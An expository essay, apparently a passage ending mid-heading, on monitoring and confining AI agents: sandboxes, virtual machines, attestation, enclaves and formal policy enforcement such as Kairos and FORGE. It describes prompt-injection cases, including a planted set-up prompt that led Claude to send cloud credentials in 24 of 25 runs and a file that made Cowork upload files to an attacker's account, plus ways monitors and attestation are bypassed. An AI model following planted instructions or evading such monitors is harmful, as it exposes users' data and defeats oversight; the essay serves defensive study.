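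The monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer it. It holds a deferred file change in a separate layer, where the agent can use the changed file while the real folder stays unchanged. It can also hold certain outgoing requests and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the contents of a web page, the monitor has to decide before sending the request.

A written policy decides most cases. It allows an action if the details that direct it, such as a message's recipient, come from a trusted source like the user's instructions, and if the data is permitted to go to that destination. Doubtful cases go to what the paper calls an oracle, which was another language model in the tests but could be a person.

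The paper's own example best shows the advantage of waiting. An agent is setting up a project from an online guide, and one step is to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Kairos holds the script and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key, so the policy blocks the request and the oracle discards the script. A monitor that had to decide before the script ran would have had much less evidence, because many legitimate guides include the same step.

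The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. All figures are percentages:

| Test suite | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, Kairos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 47.0 | 2.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8 | 1.7 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
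| AutoDojo (attacks adapted to the defence) | 52.4 | 8.8 | 66.7 | 65.3 |

When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every doubtful action on AgentDojo, attack success stayed about the same but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its tasks, so deferral accounts for about half of the completed work. On open-ended tasks under attack, however, deferral reduced completion from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent because later steps depended on actions that Kairos was holding. The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Calls to the oracle increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent under attack.

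The test suites only simulate tools, so these results do not show that the monitor can judge raw file operations and network requests this well. No action crossed a virtual machine boundary. Instead, an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy could still use the tool's name and the role of its arguments. At the real boundary, it would have only paths, destinations and contents. Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap and say that no existing benchmark measures its effect. The delays were measured at the real boundary, so the evidence that Kairos is fast is more direct than the evidence that it decides well.

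The guarantee that every action crosses the monitor assumes that the virtual machine has no exits that bypass the monitor and that the host is trustworthy. It does not depend on the benchmarks. Kairos logs traffic to the model's provider without holding it, because an agent with a hosted model could not work otherwise.

### Claude Code's process sandbox

Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

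Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command in the sandbox can read files, but it can write only in the project's workspace and has no network access by default. These limits also apply to any program that the command starts. If the test suite launches a helper, the operating system stops the helper from changing the mail folder, even though the harness has no information about the helper. The harness no longer has to request approval for each command, and permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

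The 84 per cent figure measures the reduction in interruptions, not in accidents. The argument that the sandbox is safer depends on where its limits are. Reading is largely unrestricted, so a command might still read the saved passwords, and the network limit has to stop it from sending them anywhere. Anthropic has released the sandbox's source code, so outsiders can inspect it. This is useful because products in this field seldom have thorough documentation, as Willison (2026) complains in *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own.

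Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic says that the agent's own file tools, its tool servers and its hooks (commands set to run at particular moments) run directly on the host. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* guide explains that to put all of them behind one boundary, the user has to run the entire Claude Code process inside a sandbox or container. A process outside the built-in sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. A careless approval, or a model misled by planted instructions, can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

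Start-up was a weak point too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings, which could contain commands, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder had included initialization in complete mediation to prevent this kind of problem.

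### Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to expect its users to judge shell commands. The first version ran the whole agent, including the harness, in a virtual machine. The user chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and the agent could reach almost nothing else on the computer. Passwords and other credentials stayed on the host. No component outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, which removed the weakness of Claude Code's outer process. However, a complete virtual machine had to start before the agent could do anything.

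Sharing a folder brought back one of Garfinkel's problems, because a symbolic link inside the permitted folder may point to a file outside it. The software must therefore resolve the link before checking whether the location is allowed. Anthropic also lets users share a folder as read-only, or as writable with deletion forbidden.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model, out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Before the move, the entire product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. A loop on the host can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine. That seems right for the code, but the loop now runs on the host with the user's files, so the limits on the agent also depend on the loop working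 correctly.

Local tool servers also moved out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated. Some also needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. This move more clearly reduced confinement. Anthropic sends tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results, but the virtual machine does not limit what a server does on the host between the call and the result. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to enable.

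Companies' security teams found when they evaluated Cowork that the virtual machine also hid Claude's activity from their monitoring software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch programs and files for signs of an attack. This software runs on the host, and the isolation that confined Claude also prevented it from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. It could detect only one opaque process running the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs of what happened inside, but only afterwards, and Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

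A monitor at the virtual machine's boundary, like the one in Kairos, could give a company a live record of the files and connections that the agent touches outside the machine, but not of what its programs do inside. Some engineers would therefore put monitors inside too. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) reviews many products, including Microsoft Execution Containers, and favours several nested layers with monitoring throughout. akingscote expects the hard part to be processing millions of signals quickly enough to act on them. Monitors inside the virtual machine could record what the agent's programs do there, but the agent could alter them if it gained administrator rights on that machine.

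## Tamper-proofing when someone else owns the machine

An agent inside a virtual machine ordinarily cannot alter a monitor on the host, but the laptop's owner can. Calling a monitor tamper-proof is therefore incomplete without specifying who or what it must resist. Anderson wanted the mechanism to resist changes made by hand as well as by a program, and the person best placed to change a laptop by hand is often its owner.

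The agent, an outside attacker, an ordinary user, and an owner with administrator rights and physical access could each try to tamper with the monitor. Five protections are common. The monitor can run under a separate account that the agent's account cannot change, or the kernel can enforce the rules. A hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, can keep the agent inside one and the monitor outside it. Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of start-up software before running it. A hardware security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores keys and signs statements about what the computer has loaded.

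The table assumes that the protections have no flaws and that the agent runs without administrator rights.

| Protection | Agent | Outside attacker | Ordinary user | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Holds | Holds until the attacker gains administrator rights | Holds | Fails |
| Kernel enforcement | Holds | Holds until the attacker gains administrator rights | Holds | Fails |
| Hypervisor | Holds | Holds until the attacker controls the host | Holds | Fails, because the owner can turn it off |
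| Secure boot | Blocks altered start-up software | Blocks altered start-up software | Blocks altered start-up software | Fails if the owner can change the start-up settings |
| Hardware security chip | Keeps its keys secret | Keeps its keys secret | Keeps its keys secret | Keeps its keys secret unless a physical attack succeeds, but cannot make a monitor run |

### The agent and the outside attacker

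Microsoft publishes a list of Windows security boundaries in which it intends to fix serious flaws. Under these boundaries, one user cannot tamper with another's data without authorization, a program without administrator rights cannot tamper with the kernel, and one Hyper-V virtual machine cannot tamper with another. If the coding agent has its own account without administrator rights, a monitor in the kernel or in another account is tamper-proof against it, in the sense that Microsoft treats any failure as a fault to fix. This policy does not cover Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel. Microsoft recommends Hyper-V-isolated containers for programs that may be hostile.

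An agent that uses the programmer's account is much less restricted, and may even be able to write to the monitor's settings and logs. If the programmer is an administrator, Windows still runs most programs with limited rights and shows a User Account Control prompt before granting full rights. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, explains that the prompt was never a hard boundary, and Microsoft does not promise security updates for ways around it. Microsoft developed a stronger replacement, Administrator Protection, but had disabled it as of December 2025 because of a compatibility problem. The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account.

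An outside attacker starts without an account or the laptop. If the attacker steals the laptop while it is switched off, disk encryption protects the files. An attacker who gets in over the network and then obtains high privileges is a greater danger to a monitor. University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* notes that some advanced ransomware attackers got into the kernel and disabled the anti-malware software before the main attack. Endpoint security software that is very good at detecting ordinary malware can still fail against an attacker who has the same privileges it does.

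### Ordinary users and administrators

An employee whose company keeps the administrator password can run programs but cannot change the kernel or remove the company's security software. An employee who has the laptop at home could try to start it with different system software. Secure boot is meant to prevent this, and Microsoft's stated goal is that only authorized code can run before the operating system. Company device management depends on this arrangement. It is an encouraging precedent for monitoring AI agents, but an easy one, because the company that wants the monitor also owns the machine. If the company gives its programmers administrator rights, they are in nearly the same position as owners.

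Microsoft's published position is that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary". It counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base of Windows because they can already disable security features and uninstall security updates. Raymond (2010) explained the reasoning on Microsoft's developer blog, using a kernel flaw that only an administrator could exploit. He wrote that the flaw was a bug and needed fixing, but that an administrator gained nothing by exploiting it because they already had full control of the machine.

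Researchers at the security company SafeBreach disagree. SC Media reports that they argued Microsoft's definition leaves Windows open to malware that gains administrator rights and uses them to neutralize security controls. Raymond's argument is convincing when an owner wants control of their own computer, but less so when malware has that control, or an agent to which a careless owner has given full rights, because neither should have had it.

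Microsoft uses its list to decide which flaws get security updates, so the list does not show that an administrator can easily get into the kernel. But if someone puts a monitor in the Windows kernel to oversee the laptop's owner, Microsoft does not promise that the owner cannot remove it.

Windows offers some narrower protection against administrators. It has a second kernel, the Secure Kernel, to which Microsoft does not apply the exception for administrators. Microsoft also lists a feature that should stop even an attacker with administrator rights from copying out certain protected keys. An administrator might therefore be unable to read a monitor's key but still able to turn the monitor off.

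An owner with physical access can also, for example, change the start-up settings or reinstall the operating system. The security chip can provide evidence that someone else can use to check which software the laptop started, but it can't prevent any of these changes.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a device's hardware signs evidence of which software the device has loaded, and another party checks that evidence. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, approved the document, but it describes a general architecture and does not specify a protocol.

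Suppose the programmer's employer wants to release its source code only to laptops that have started an approved kernel and monitor. The laptop is the attester, a checking service is the verifier, and the server that holds the code is the relying party. The process has four steps:

1. **Measurement.** Code in the laptop's read-only memory computes a fingerprint of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the monitor.
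2. **Signed evidence.** The verifier sends the laptop an unpredictable number. The security chip signs the fingerprints together with this number, so the laptop cannot reuse an old reply.
3. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, relying on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for the chip. It compares the fingerprints with reference values for the approved software and issues a result.
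4. **Decision.** The code server applies its own policy to the result and grants or refuses access.

The laptop can give the verifier's result to the server itself (the passport model), or it can send its evidence to the server, which forwards it to the verifier (the background-check model).

The owner can still replace the monitor, but the fingerprints will no longer match and the server can withhold the code. This works only if the owner cannot forge the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract the signing keys or modify the part that does the measuring. But the chips that hold the keys have had flaws. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* describes two that affected a wide range of AMD processors. Intel researchers found that these flaws could let someone with privileged access to the machine, which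 many owners have, forge attestation keys.

Even genuine evidence has limits. The unpredictable number shows that the chip signed recently, but the fingerprints may date from when the laptop started, and the software may have changed since. A matching fingerprint also identifies the monitor but doesn't show that it works correctly.

The most important limit of attestation for overseeing agents is that it covers only one device. An owner can keep an approved laptop that has a working monitor and passes every check, then run an open-weight model unchecked on a second computer. The employer can refuse to give its code to the second computer, and Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a company may want to admit only laptops it legally owns, even if others are healthy. But evidence from the first laptop can't show that there is no second computer, and if the agent on the second computer needs nothing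 from a relying party, that computer never has to attest.

### Enclaves

An enclave protects running code and its data from whoever operates the machine. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain a version that protects an entire virtual machine on a server. They work for a company in this field but are candid about what the design leaves out.

AMD's processor creates a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine and encrypts the machine's data before it leaves the chip for main memory. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, but it can access only encrypted memory, and the hardware detects attempts to tamper with the contents. The processor also signs a measurement of what the virtual machine contained when it started, so a customer can check the code remotely. Customers no longer have to trust the operator's hypervisor or administrators,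 but they still have to trust AMD, the code inside the virtual machine, and the operator not to attack the hardware physically. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and controls the hardware, so customers still depend on the technicians of a company whose software the design treats as untrusted.

The operator would have difficulty altering a monitor in an enclave unnoticed. The operator could still turn it off, because the design does not guarantee that the enclave keeps running. The operator could also run the agent where its actions never reach the monitor. An enclave helps make a monitor tamper-proof against the operator but does not provide complete mediation.

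A developer can make the monitor harder to discard by putting it in the same enclave as something the owner needs. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sends a device the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device passes attestation, and they include the customer among the people who might try to look at the model. If the enclave holds both the monitor and the customer's only usable copy of the model, the customer can't turn off the monitor without also turning off the model. This doesn't constrain an owner who can download a comparable open-weight model.

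The case that enclaves resist attack has weakened. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on server enclaves, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another, which affects both Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines and can forge attestation on Intel's. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation, for the same reason. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against. Asad and colleagues instead take the attacks as confirmation that the designers were right to exclude them. The technical documents state the exclusion clearly, but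 it is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect against the operator, who has the hardware.

Keeping the machine in a guarded data centre reduces the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that an attacker who cannot reach the machine cannot mount the 2025 attacks, although removing the main cause of those attacks would require new hardware. But a remote customer cannot easily confirm that the machine is guarded. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) says that ordinary attestation reports contain no evidence that the machine is in a place protected from physical attacks, and proposes that cloud providers sign an additional statement tying the enclave to hardware on their own premises.

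Attackers can exploit some recent flaws without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports one in AMD's server processors that could let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could verify a genuine server but still send its data to a malicious one.

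Enclaves can still give useful protection against an operator who controls the software but will not tamper with the hardware. They are a weak basis for overseeing an owner at home, who has unlimited private access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their attack is aimed at servers, so people need not worry about it on everyday laptops and phones. That reassures owners who fear an attack, but it doesn't show that a laptop could protect a monitor from the laptop's owner.

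### Copy protection and anti-cheat software

Film and game companies have tried for decades to enforce rules on their customers' computers. Security researchers call an attack by the person using the device a man-at-the-end attack. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, class both copy protection and anti-cheat software as defences against such attacks, and say that designers expect many of these defences to slow or deter attackers without stopping them completely. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel also designed its first enclaves, released in 2015, for copy protection on desktop computers.

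Anti-cheat software has the better-documented record. Collins and colleagues tested the defences of 11 popular shooting games and surveyed 80 websites that sold cheats, programs that give a player an unfair advantage, such as seeing opponents through walls. Cheats were on sale for every game, and subscriptions cost from about $10 to $240 a month. The researchers estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people a month bought cheats from these sites, and that the sites' combined revenue was between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year.

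Cheat developers commonly used weaknesses in the Windows kernel's protections to get into the kernel themselves, even though the defenders started with an advantage. Most leading anti-cheat systems run in the kernel with Microsoft's approval, which the cheats lack, and the players use unmodified copies of Windows. Collins and colleagues reason that if the kernel's protections worked and the games were well written, the cheats should fail.

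Cheats for the better-defended games still cost more and were unavailable more often, and neither a game's popularity nor its age explained the prices. The most effective defences ran in the kernel from start-up and kept checking that nothing had altered the kernel. Eleven games is a small sample, and prices don't measure how many people stopped cheating, but this is reasonable evidence that tamper resistance raises an owner's costs even when it does not keep the owner out.

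Cheats are also less common on games consoles, where Collins and colleagues say they are harder to develop. They add that console players tend to be less competitive, so the hardware may not fully explain the difference.

Game companies can also keep the important checks on their own servers. The server works out what happens in the game and sends each player's computer only what it needs to draw the scene, so a cheat has less to reveal or change. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reproduces one researcher's ratings of the alternatives. Refusing to trust the player's computer scores 4 out of 4 for resistance to tampering and 4 for non-invasiveness, while a kernel driver scores 3 and 2. The server-based approach needs more computing power and can slow down a fast game.

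A monitor for agents on an owner's laptop would probably work about as well as anti-cheat software does on a player's computer. It could deter casual removal, and a developer that kept updating it could make removal difficult. But a game company can punish a cheater it catches by closing their account, and an owner whose agent runs entirely on the laptop may have no account to close.

### Control of one's own device

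The argument for imposing oversight on an unwilling owner is that an agent can harm other people. Cheating spoils a game for players who never agreed to it and cannot inspect the cheater's computer. Birkholz and colleagues mention more serious cases, such as a compromised laptop that endangers other machines on a network, or a device that sends commands to a power grid. An agent that breaks into other people's computers also harms people besides its owner, and the owner cannot consent on their behalf to running it without a monitor.

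However, a monitor that the owner cannot remove gives someone else control of the owner's computer and may put the owner at risk. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) compares kernel anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system, and finds that there is often little difference between them. A rogue anti-cheat system could severely damage the computers that run it. Even honest kernel software can do great damage by accident, as CrowdStrike's security software did when it failed in 2024.

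Privacy is another objection. In a legal analysis discussed by Alangari and Alharbi, Greidanus argues that European Union law generally requires anti-cheat software to get the user's informed consent before scanning beyond the game. Greidanus found that most games' privacy policies mentioned such scanning only vaguely. Attestation can also reveal a lot about a device and its user, although Birkholz and colleagues describe methods that prove a device belongs to an approved group without identifying the device.

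Locking out the owner can also weaken oversight. The owner may care most about what the agent is doing on the laptop, and may want to install a different monitor or inspect the existing one. A strict attestation policy would reject a kernel the owner had modified for this purpose, just as it would reject one modified to let the agent act unchecked. The reference values determine which changes are acceptable, and someone other than the owner usually chooses them.

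The conflict is milder when a company protects only what it supplies. An employer can refuse to send its code to an unapproved laptop without controlling what else the owner does with the laptop. Windows handles copy protection similarly. An owner can switch on a test mode that accepts drivers without Microsoft's signature, but some functions for playing protected media then stop working. Withholding access does not protect the victims of an agent that already has everything it needs on the laptop. Protecting them on the device would mean overriding the owner, with tools that have so far mostly made tampering harder.

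## What a monitor cannot decide even if it sees every action

Anderson's third requirement, that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, depends less than the other two on who owns the laptop. A proof that a monitor is correct holds on any machine that meets the proof's assumptions. But the proof shows only that the monitor follows its rules, which may still allow harmful actions. There are also some policies that no monitor can enforce just by watching a program run.

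### The cost of proof

The standard example of a verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full privileges. Even device drivers run outside it, as ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that the C code matches a formal specification of what the kernel should do. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the job at that point:

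| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly |
| Code that the proof covers | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Effort, including design and programming | About 25 person-years |
| Faults found in the C code | 160, of which 144 came to light during the proof |

The proof has about 27 lines for every line of verified code. The developers thought they could repeat the work in less than 10 person-years.

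*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) extended the earlier proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. The proofs still assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the hand-written assembly were correct. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a proved property since 2009. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed a proof that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorization on 64-bit ARM processors.

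seL4 is tiny by the standards of most operating systems. Son's experimental Anima OS has more than thirty times as much code, and the kernels on ordinary laptops are far larger still. Until recently, 25 person-years for a few thousand lines would have ruled out proof for almost any monitor that a company might install.

AI has made formal proof much cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about all of xv6, a small teaching kernel. The proof took 102 days, including time to develop the method, and AI agents wrote much of it under detailed human direction. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40. AI has also helped prove properties of widely used software. According to Anthropic's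 *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report over three million lines of proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

A monitor can therefore be much larger than Anderson had in mind and still come with a proof. A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, but a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behavior. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports several faults that survived verification, including an encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings. In one of these cases, the proof was correct but the specification left out the property that mattered.

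If the monitor is an AI model, the main obstacle to proving that it decides correctly is specifying what it should refuse. A proof checker cannot work with a condition such as "refuse any command the user would object to", so developers have to measure how often the model is right. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a model to approve or refuse commands on the user's behalf. Anthropic found that it blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions. Proving that no command runs without the model's verdict would not change either figure.

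### Policies that depend on other runs

A monitor that is a simple program with exact rules also has limits, because it can observe only what actually happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, policies that forbid some definite bad event. Whether a run violates such a policy must depend on that run alone, and any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Later steps can't make up for a violation, because the monitor has no way to determine whether the program will reach them.

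For example, a monitor can enforce a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor allows every action until the first read, then blocks every send. It only has to store whether a read has happened.

A ban on leaking information is different, because whether a message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have sent in runs that never took place. Suppose the coding agent reads the file of saved passwords and then sends the message "done". The message reveals something about the passwords if the agent would have sent something else for a different password, and nothing if it would have sent "done" regardless. The monitor receives the same read and the same message in both cases. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this type can enforce this policy exactly.

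Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, and so block some harmless runs. For a coding agent with a hosted model, that ban would end the session after the agent read its first file, because the harness has to send the file's text to the model. A monitor that can also hold actions back, as Kairos does, can enforce some further policies, but it still has to decide from a single run.

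Schneider's limit does not apply to a theorem prover, because it examines the code and can cover every possible run. This is how Proofcraft could prove a confidentiality result for seL4. The proof holds whatever the applications do, so seL4 can keep two programs apart. But if a single agent has legitimate access to both the passwords and the network, the kernel has no basis for stopping it from sending the passwords out.

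### Leaks through permitted actions

Schneider's result leaves open whether a strict enough rule could stop every leak in practice. Lampson (1973) had already shown why stopping every leak is difficult in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. In what Lampson called the confinement problem, a customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

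Suppose a program charges for its work, and its owner gets a copy of the bill. Without writing a forbidden file or sending a forbidden message, the program can choose charges that encode some of the customer's data. The bill is a legitimate channel that the program misuses. Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For instance, a program can affect how fast a shared computer runs, and another program can observe the change.

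Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, including the operating system. He considered this impractical. A designer could instead try to list and block every channel, including covert channels, which are edges missing from the graph. But Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

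A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit the amount. Lampson estimated that a standard form for the bill would reduce the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. Whether that is acceptable depends on the secret. Tens of bits cannot hold a customer database, but one bit can reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer. An agent that uses a hosted model needs a far wider channel than a bill, because its normal work includes sending the provider long passages of text.

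### The confused deputy

Lampson's program is dishonest, but an honest program can also do harm through actions that pass every check. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the billing records.

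Mediation was complete, at least for this file. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. seL4 uses capabilities, and five of its six system calls require one.

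A coding agent is a deputy of the same kind. It has the programmer's permissions, and it reads web pages and files written by people who don't have them. In a prompt injection, it uses the programmer's authority to carry out a stranger's request. Capabilities alone help less here than they did for the compiler. The compiler's code wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model processes all its text together, and the resulting tool call has no label showing whose request it carries out.

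### Three findings from Anthropic

One example in Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products is approval fatigue in Claude Code. Users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts and grew less attentive over time. Anthropic concluded that the prompts, which were meant to provide oversight, could arguably reduce it. Even if most of the requests deserved approval, the figure shows that a person can have the power to stop every action and seldom use it. Anthropic expects this to worsen as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

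In the second finding, the user was paying attention but had been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine list of set-up steps, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

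All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not mean that 96 per cent of such attacks would work, but the reason for the failure is more general. Anthropic's safeguards in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have helped, such as keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request whatever its apparent purpose.

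The third case shows that a limit on the environment can fail too. The list of approved domains for Claude Cowork's egress proxy included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The proxy correctly allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

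Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but it now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. Approving Anthropic's service so that Claude could run also let the agent upload files to any account on the service. A code-hosting site or an online document editor on the list would raise the same problem.

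To fix this, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its service. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued to that session, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. This adds a check on whose account a request uses, which the original proxy lacked because it checked only the destination. The new proxy also blocks certain headers that could make the server fetch material itself. It has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. This has the drawback of putting the check on the same side of the boundary as the agent's code.

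Anthropic concludes that custom components deserve suspicion, since the hypervisor and the other standard parts held up while its own proxy failed. The advice is sensible, but proving the original proxy's code correct would not have prevented the leak, because the proxy did what its designers intended. They had not considered what else the approved domain could do.

### Tracking what influenced an action

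One way to address these failures is to give the monitor better information and more exact rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records the provenance of each action, meaning the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language in which every query over a finite set of facts has a definite answer.

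In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary back to the user. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a confidential file, and then tries to send an email to that address. FORGE stops the email before it goes out and assembles these facts:

| Fact | What supplies it |
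|---|---|
| The action sends something to an external recipient | The tool call and information about recipients |
| The vendor's document is untrusted | A classification by whoever set up the system |
| The internal file is sensitive | A classification by whoever set up the system |
| The email depends on both of them | FORGE's record of the session |

The policy then labels anything that depends on untrusted material as tainted, and anything that depends on sensitive material as carrying a secret. It applies these two rules repeatedly, so the labels follow information through any number of steps. FORGE refuses any external message that has both labels.

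This policy is stricter than a ban on leaks, as Schneider's result requires. FORGE treats each model reply as depending on the whole conversation the model received, because it cannot determine which parts affected the reply. Once the agent has read both files, the policy would therefore block even an external email that said only "thank you".

Palumbo and colleagues tested two other policies on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Hempel and colleagues also used. One is a strict information-flow policy from earlier research, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has taken in untrusted content. Their own provenance policy instead asks whether the user requested an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. All the runs in the table also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figures are percentages:

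| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

The provenance policy stopped most of the attacks that got past the simple defence, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks in ordinary use. The much cruder list of permitted tools achieved most of the same reduction in successful attacks, with about half the loss in completed tasks. FORGE looks better where an organisation already has detailed rules. In simulated airline customer service, with the airline's rules written in Datalog, the agents' success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. FORGE gives a reason when it refuses an action, so the agent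 can correct its mistake and try again.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy forbids will not happen, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts it relies on are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a program can bypass the monitor by opening a network connection without the libraries that FORGE watches. Some of the remaining AgentDojo attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. A language model can translate a policy from English into Datalog, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to review it.

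### Deciding with uncertain facts

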